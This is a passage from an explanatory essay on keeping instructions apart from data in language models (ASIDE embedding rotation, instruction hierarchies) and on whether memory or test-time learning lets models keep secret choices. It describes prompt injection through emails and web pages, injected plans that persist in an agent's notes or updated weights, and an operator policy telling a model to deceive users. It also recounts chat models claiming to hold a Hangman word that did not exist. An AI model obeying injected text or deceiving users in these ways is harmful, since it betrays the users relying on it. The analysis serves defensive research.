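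The method cannot determine which instruction should take priority, so someone has to specify which passages to strengthen. In another experiment, a single message contained one instruction from a person of high standing, such as a chief executive, and another from a person of low standing. When Zeng and colleagues strengthened the lower-status instruction, the rate at which Llama followed the higher-status one fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

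### Marking the source in the embeddings

Another approach marks the source of each token in the model's input. In 2024, Tong Wu and colleagues introduced segment embeddings, which are learned vectors, one for each kind of source. The model adds the matching vector to each token's embedding, which is the vector the token has before the first layer. As a result, "delete" enters the first layer as a different vector in a system prompt than in an email.

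Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings instead. Instructions keep their usual embeddings, while the model turns the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. For a vector of two numbers, the rotation is

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

If "delete" has the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction, ASIDE rotates it to (−1, 3) in a document. The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, because 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, which ASIDE rotates in pairs. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train. A segment embedding of (1, 2) would instead move "delete" to (4, 3) and shift every other data token by the same amount.

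In two dimensions, a rotated embedding such as (−1, 3) might already be the ordinary embedding of another word. Zverev and colleagues rely on evidence that real embeddings occupy only part of the available space, which would leave room for rotated copies in a different subspace. When they used rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly before the first layer, and the distinction remained clearer in later layers than in any other version they tested. With segment embeddings, the probe was also perfect at first, but its accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model.

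The researchers fine-tuned six base models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no attacks. The ordinary versions had marker tokens and a prompt explaining which parts were data. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. Utility is how often the model carries out instructions in the same test set. The table gives percentages for four of the six models.

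| Model | Separation: ordinary | Separation: segment embeddings | Separation: ASIDE | Utility: ordinary | Utility: ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

ASIDE improved separation in every model, while segment embeddings gave no consistent benefit. Zverev and colleagues say ASIDE caused no loss of performance, which holds for these four models but overstates the results for the other two. Utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral 7B, although Mistral did slightly better on a separate test of general helpfulness.

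The rotation also made instructions hidden in documents less likely to succeed. On one text benchmark, their success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. When the researchers undid the rotation for only the hidden instruction, the ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often, which shows that the embeddings themselves are responsible. The rotation helped less against hostile users, with no improvement on one of four benchmarks.

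ASIDE depends on software to mark which text is data. An email program can do this, and a stranger who sends an email can't prevent the rotation. The researchers tested only single exchanges and two kinds of source. The rotation also can't determine what to do with the email in Kariyappa and Suh's example, which should get a reply in one case and a summary in the other.

Any such marking may have limits. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect protection is impossible when instructions and data share embeddings and nothing enforces their separation. One part of the argument is that a shared representation can't reliably reveal where text came from, a problem ASIDE directly addresses. Another is that shared attention lets untrusted text into the computation that controls behaviour, which ASIDE doesn't prevent. To summarise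 a document, a model has to let it affect the answer. The theorem rules out perfect protection but gives little indication of how rare failures can become.

### Who constrains the top-ranked source?

A model that has learned to rank instructions by source can ignore an order in a web page and still obey the same order from its user. This makes the ranking more useful than a general resistance to instructions. But it doesn't settle conflicts within one source, such as when a user's instruction is contradicted by a run of that user's own examples and the model follows the examples.

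Training a model to rank instructions by their source also doesn't give it values. Guo and colleagues' training rewards a model for saying "kiwi" because a higher-ranked message requires it, and would reward any other word the message required. The large fall in unsafe behaviour depended on a safety policy in the system prompt. If the operator replaced that policy with an order to deceive users, a model that followed only the ranking would have no reason to object, and more effective hierarchy training would make it harder for users to talk the model out of the deception.

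In the formula, B₀ contains every possible response, so nothing restricts the highest-ranked source. Developers partly want this, because a company must be able to turn a general model into a Spanish tutor or a legal assistant. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can write its system prompt, which has the highest authority in the context. To limit what that person can get from the model, values training has to remove some responses from B₀ before any message arrives.

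## Would memory or learning during use give a model lasting commitments?

An ordinary model's dispositions come from its weights, and whatever it picks up during a conversation is in the text. It therefore has no obvious place to store a choice that it makes partway through and doesn't write down. Some tasks depend on such choices, such as negotiation, where an agent may need to choose a lowest acceptable price and keep to it without revealing it. Adding memory, or letting the weights change during use, might solve this, but it could also make the effects of a hostile text last longer.

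### Twenty questions without an object

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object and a person tries to guess it. The model may reply that it has thought of something, but nothing in the conversation records an object. It then gives answers that fit its earlier ones.

The player can show this by asking the model to reveal its object at the end of the game, then having the software generate that reply again. The model sometimes names a different object that also fits all its answers. Someone who had really chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

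Shanahan and colleagues compare the object in twenty questions to the character a model plays. In their view, the model never commits to one character but maintains a range of possible ones, which the conversation narrows. They were writing mainly about base models. The comparison fits a trained assistant less well because post-training makes one character much more likely before the conversation begins, while the rules of twenty questions don't favor any object.

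### The Hangman theorem

In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the correct ones. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use the game to prove a limit on models that see only the visible conversation. They define such a model as one whose reply y at turn t depends only on the earlier conversation H and the new message x:

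y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

Here π gives the probability of each possible reply, and the model may pick among them at random. The host must meet two conditions. Hidden-state consistency requires every reply to fit one fixed secret. Public underdetermination requires the conversation so far to fit at least one other secret too, so the host hasn't revealed the answer.

Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E", which fits both "cake" and "game". The proof then goes as follows:

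1. Either word could be the one the host chose, and the conversation so far is the same in both cases.
2. The player guesses K. The right reply is yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game".
3. The model sees the same text in both cases, so its probability of replying yes must also be the same.
4. That probability would have to be 100% for "cake" and 0% for "game", which is impossible.

Picking replies at random doesn't help. If the model outputs "yes" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time when the word is "cake" and 70% of the time when the word is "game".

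Baldelli and colleagues state the result for any task with at least two possible secrets, but the first step of the proof also requires that the model could have chosen either of two secret words after the same conversation. If its weights always lead it to "cake" in this situation, that requirement isn't met. The model can answer every guess correctly for "cake" without having recorded the choice, and the player still can't tell which word it is. Such a model meets both conditions as defined, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

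The theorem therefore limits choices that vary from one conversation to the next, but not dispositions stored in the weights. An honest model doesn't have to remember deciding to be honest, because the same weights process every turn. The theorem doesn't affect a stated promise either, since the promise becomes part of the conversation.

### Testing whether there is a secret

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four turns of Hangman against each one, then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the board, and one of them was the revealed word. A model passed if it answered yes only to the revealed word and had not leaked it earlier.

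They also ran a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. They gave some of the models a private memory, a short block of notes that the software adds to the prompt every turn without showing the user. In one setup the model decided when to update its notes, and in another the software made it update them every turn. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that two of the models passed when they rewrote their notes in full at each update.

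| Memory | Hangman: GPT-OSS-120B | Hangman: Qwen3-32B | Illness: GPT-OSS-120B | Illness: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 26 | 12 |
| Mem0, which stores facts from the conversation | 6 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 82 | 94 | 54 | 16 |
| Private notes, model decides when to update | 72 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 98 | 92 | 96 | 18 |

Private notes solved most of the problem in Hangman when the software enforced the updates. One model's notes contained the line "Secret word: planet" and the letters guessed so far. Mem0, a commercial-style memory system, saves facts from the dialogue for later use. In one game, it saved that the user wanted to guess H and had six lives, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the dialogue.

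The notes didn't help Qwen3-32B play the patient, because it tended to reveal the illness during the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training it to be open and helpful caused this.

Models without memory still passed some games, possibly because their choices were far from random. When asked to reveal a word, GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured "planet", GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python" and Qwen3-32B leaned towards "elephant". In the illness game, GPT-OSS-120B often chose sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease. A strong preference in the weights can partly replace a record of the choice, because the model may give the same answer each time. This might also explain some of Mem0's 50% in the illness game, which Baldelli and colleagues don't discuss when they conclude that such systems do no better than models without memory.

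### Did a secret choice change, or was there none?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* but interpreted it differently. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers and answered questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43% of turns, and nearly every model tested changed its answer at least once in almost every game. The researchers describe this as drift in an internal goal.

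They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B with a penalty on how far its probabilities for the ten numbers moved from those at the first question. This reduced changes from 37% of turns to 14%, though 95% of games still had at least one. The training didn't make the model a better host. By the researchers' own reading of their consistency scores, it contradicted itself in every game, just as it had before training. (Their formula for the score would mean the opposite, but their discussion treats a high score as bad.)

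Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that there may have been no goal to drift. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text was then identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and can't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When he later asked each model which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

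He compared this with a game in which the system prompt stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability, and the changes between turns almost disappeared. When he asked for the number listed at that position instead, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases. In another version, he let the model pick an option at random and added its choice to the conversation. Its later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time.

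The models could therefore keep a secret choice once the text contained one. Nobody argued that the choice was really option 5, so this tested persistence only without opposition. It also doesn't rule out that a model leaned towards one option from the start, though that lean would be the same in every run. Shkolnikov also found that the models gave reasons to match whichever option had come up, so a reason isn't evidence that the model had made the choice earlier.

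### Hidden reasoning that lasts between turns

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they can record a choice there that the user can't see. Whether the record survives depends on the software. On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host Hangman in their ordinary chat apps. Gemini's reasoning summary showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When the user guessed A, Gemini reasoned from the word "JUNGLE" instead and replied that there was no A. All three models acted as if they had a word until the user asked whether they really did.

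Developers' interfaces have since changed. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, models before GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default. GPT-5.6 models do, provided the developer's program links or resends the earlier responses. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes a similar division. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those two lines keep all their earlier reasoning, as do Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models. Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in the Hangman demonstration, keeps only the reasoning from the current turn.

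Other companies have their own rules for handling earlier reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of reasoning that developers must send back for Gemini 3 to keep its full context. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's interface ignores earlier reasoning in a plain conversation but requires it if the model has used a tool. Both guides are for developers, so the companies' own chat apps may work differently.

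A model that keeps its reasoning should be able to host Hangman as long as it writes the word down, but it may not do so. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT showed no reasoning, and newer Claude models can skip reasoning when a request looks simple.

The record can also disappear later. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, another developer guide, explains that some Claude models can't read reasoning from certain others. If a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the interface drops the Fable model's reasoning, along with any secret word that existed only there.

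Software feeds private notes and saved reasoning back to the model as text, so both count as context. They let a choice last longer but don't make it harder to override, and they can preserve bad choices as easily as good ones. If an agent adopts a plan because of a web page and writes that plan in its notes, the plan can remain after the page has left the context. Anthropic tells developers who delete injected text from a conversation to also delete all the reasoning that came after it, which makes sense if that reasoning may contain the injected text or conclusions drawn from it.

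With newer Claude models, the interface checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages haven't changed since the model produced its reasoning. If they have, it rejects the request or drops the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article with the same title as the guide, says the check is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The check prevents someone from changing the earlier context while keeping the model's reasoning, but they can still argue against any of its conclusions in a new message.

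### A state of fixed size

In a transformer, each new token can attend to every earlier token in the window. A recurrent model instead summarises what it has read in a state of fixed size and updates that state with each token. State-space models, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, are a modern form of this design. For a single number h in the state, the update is

h_new = a·h + b·x

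Here x comes from the current token, a is the share of the old state that remains, and b is the weight of the new input. If a is 0.9, 35% of a token's contribution remains after ten more tokens and about 0.5% after fifty. If a is 0.99, 61% remains after fifty. In Mamba, a and b depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep some information for a long time and discard the rest.

This state isn't part of the visible text, but the model computes it from that text by a fixed rule. Every run with the same prompt and the same "DONE" therefore has the same state, and Shkolnikov's argument applies unchanged. A recurrent model could select a word while reading the opening message and keep it in its state, but it would select the same word in every game that opened that way. The word could vary only if something random entered the state without appearing in the conversation.

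A fixed-size state also doesn't have to limit how far examples can change a persona. In the Bayesian account, the model only has to keep a running total of the evidence, which could fit in one number. How far the examples can change the persona depends on whether that total fades.

In the earlier invented case, a rude persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each rude reply doubles them, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to their logarithm. If the accumulated total fades to 80% of its value with each further reply, it can never exceed 0.69 / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.5, however many rude replies the context contains. That multiplies the starting odds by at most 32, so the persona's probability never exceeds about 3%. Without fading, it would pass 50% at the tenth reply.

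Fading would protect the trained persona in this example, but it would also weaken legitimate instructions. If a user asks the model not to mention an illness and the effect of that request fades at the same rate, only 11% of the effect remains after ten replies. To keep the request while letting the rude examples fade, the model would need to tell them apart, and a fixed-size state doesn't provide that ability. These are inferences from the update rule, not measurements of how recurrent language models respond to contrary context.

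### Models that update weights as they read

Some models change part of their weights during use. Yu Sun and colleagues described such layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), and Google researchers developed the idea in Titans at the end of that year. In these designs, the layer's memory is itself a small model. Given a key, which represents what to look up, it should return the matching value. Each new piece of text gives it a training example.

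In the simplest version, the memory is a list of weights W, and its error for a key k and a value v is ½(W·k − v)². One step of gradient descent gives

W_new = W − η(W·k − v)k

where η sets the size of the step. The memory changes more when its prediction is further from the value in the text.

Suppose training has left W at (3, 5), so the key (1, 0) returns 3. The text now pairs that key with 4, as if it had redefined the first digit of π. With η = 0.5, the update works as follows:

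- The prediction is 3 and the error is 3 − 4 = −1, so W becomes (3.5, 5).
- If the text repeats the claim, the error is −0.5 and W becomes (3.75, 5).
- After a third repetition, W is (3.875, 5), and the memory returns 3.875 for that key.

The key (0, 1) still returns 5, because it doesn't overlap with the key in the text. The key (0.6, 0.8) does partly overlap, so it now returns 6.325 instead of 5.8. Learning one claim can therefore change the answers to related questions.

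The numbers in this memory actually change, so it still returns 3.875 if the sentence about π later falls outside attention's range. The implicit update in an ordinary transformer is only a way of describing what the context does, and it disappears when the text does.

Titans also includes a forgetting step, which multiplies the old memory by a number between 0 and 1 before adding new information. This can clear out old text, but it shrinks the memory towards zero rather than back to its trained values. If each step removes 10% and adds nothing, ten steps reduce (3.875, 5) to about (1.35, 1.74), erasing most of the trained 5 along with most of the false 3.875.

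A real model wouldn't lose everything it had learned, because most of its weights stay fixed during use. In Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from some of the same Google researchers, parts of the model that change quickly can adapt to the current text while parts that change slowly retain older information. In principle, a developer could store the model's character in parts that change slowly or not at all.

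### Protection or a longer-lasting override?

The effect on trained behaviour depends partly on when the memory resets. If the model returns to its trained state before each conversation, one user's text can't affect the next user. Within a conversation, the text can still affect the model after it is no longer available. If the changes carry over to later conversations, they alter the behaviour the model starts with.

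That would help with legitimate corrections. A model could learn a company's vocabulary once and keep it, without anyone pasting the definitions into every prompt. But the update rule above depends only on how far the prediction is from the text, not on whether the text is true or who wrote it, so it would store a false claim from a stranger's email in the same way.

Such a claim might also become harder to correct. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false facts were harder to correct when they came from training instead of a prompt. However, a few updates from a single email may have a much weaker effect than training on thousands of documents. Continual updates from hostile conversations might also wear away trained behaviour, as fine-tuning can, if they changed the weights responsible for it.

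A designer could make the update protect trained values explicitly. One way is to add a term that pulls W back towards its trained starting point W₀:

W_new = W − η(W·k − v)k − λ(W − W₀)

Activation capping does something similar for hidden states that move too far from the default assistant. In the π example, with λ = 0.1, repeating the claim endlessly would move the first weight only to about 3.83, where the two pulls balance. Once the text stopped mentioning π, the weight's distance from 3 would shrink by 10% at every step.

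But the added term would resist true corrections just as strongly as false ones. To resist only the false ones, the model would have to adjust η or λ based on the text's source and content. Separate embeddings for data could supply part of that information by marking text from a web page before the memory processes it. The model would still need to judge whether a trusted user's claim was right.

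These arguments are predictions about models that learn during use, since they follow from the update rules and from experiments on ordinary models. Researchers could test them by training the same disposition, such as honesty, into an ordinary transformer and a model with an updating memory. They would give both models the same contrary text, remove it, and measure how quickly each returned to honest answers. They would also need to give both a legitimate correction and check whether it lasted, since a memory that quickly discarded everything would do well on the first measure.
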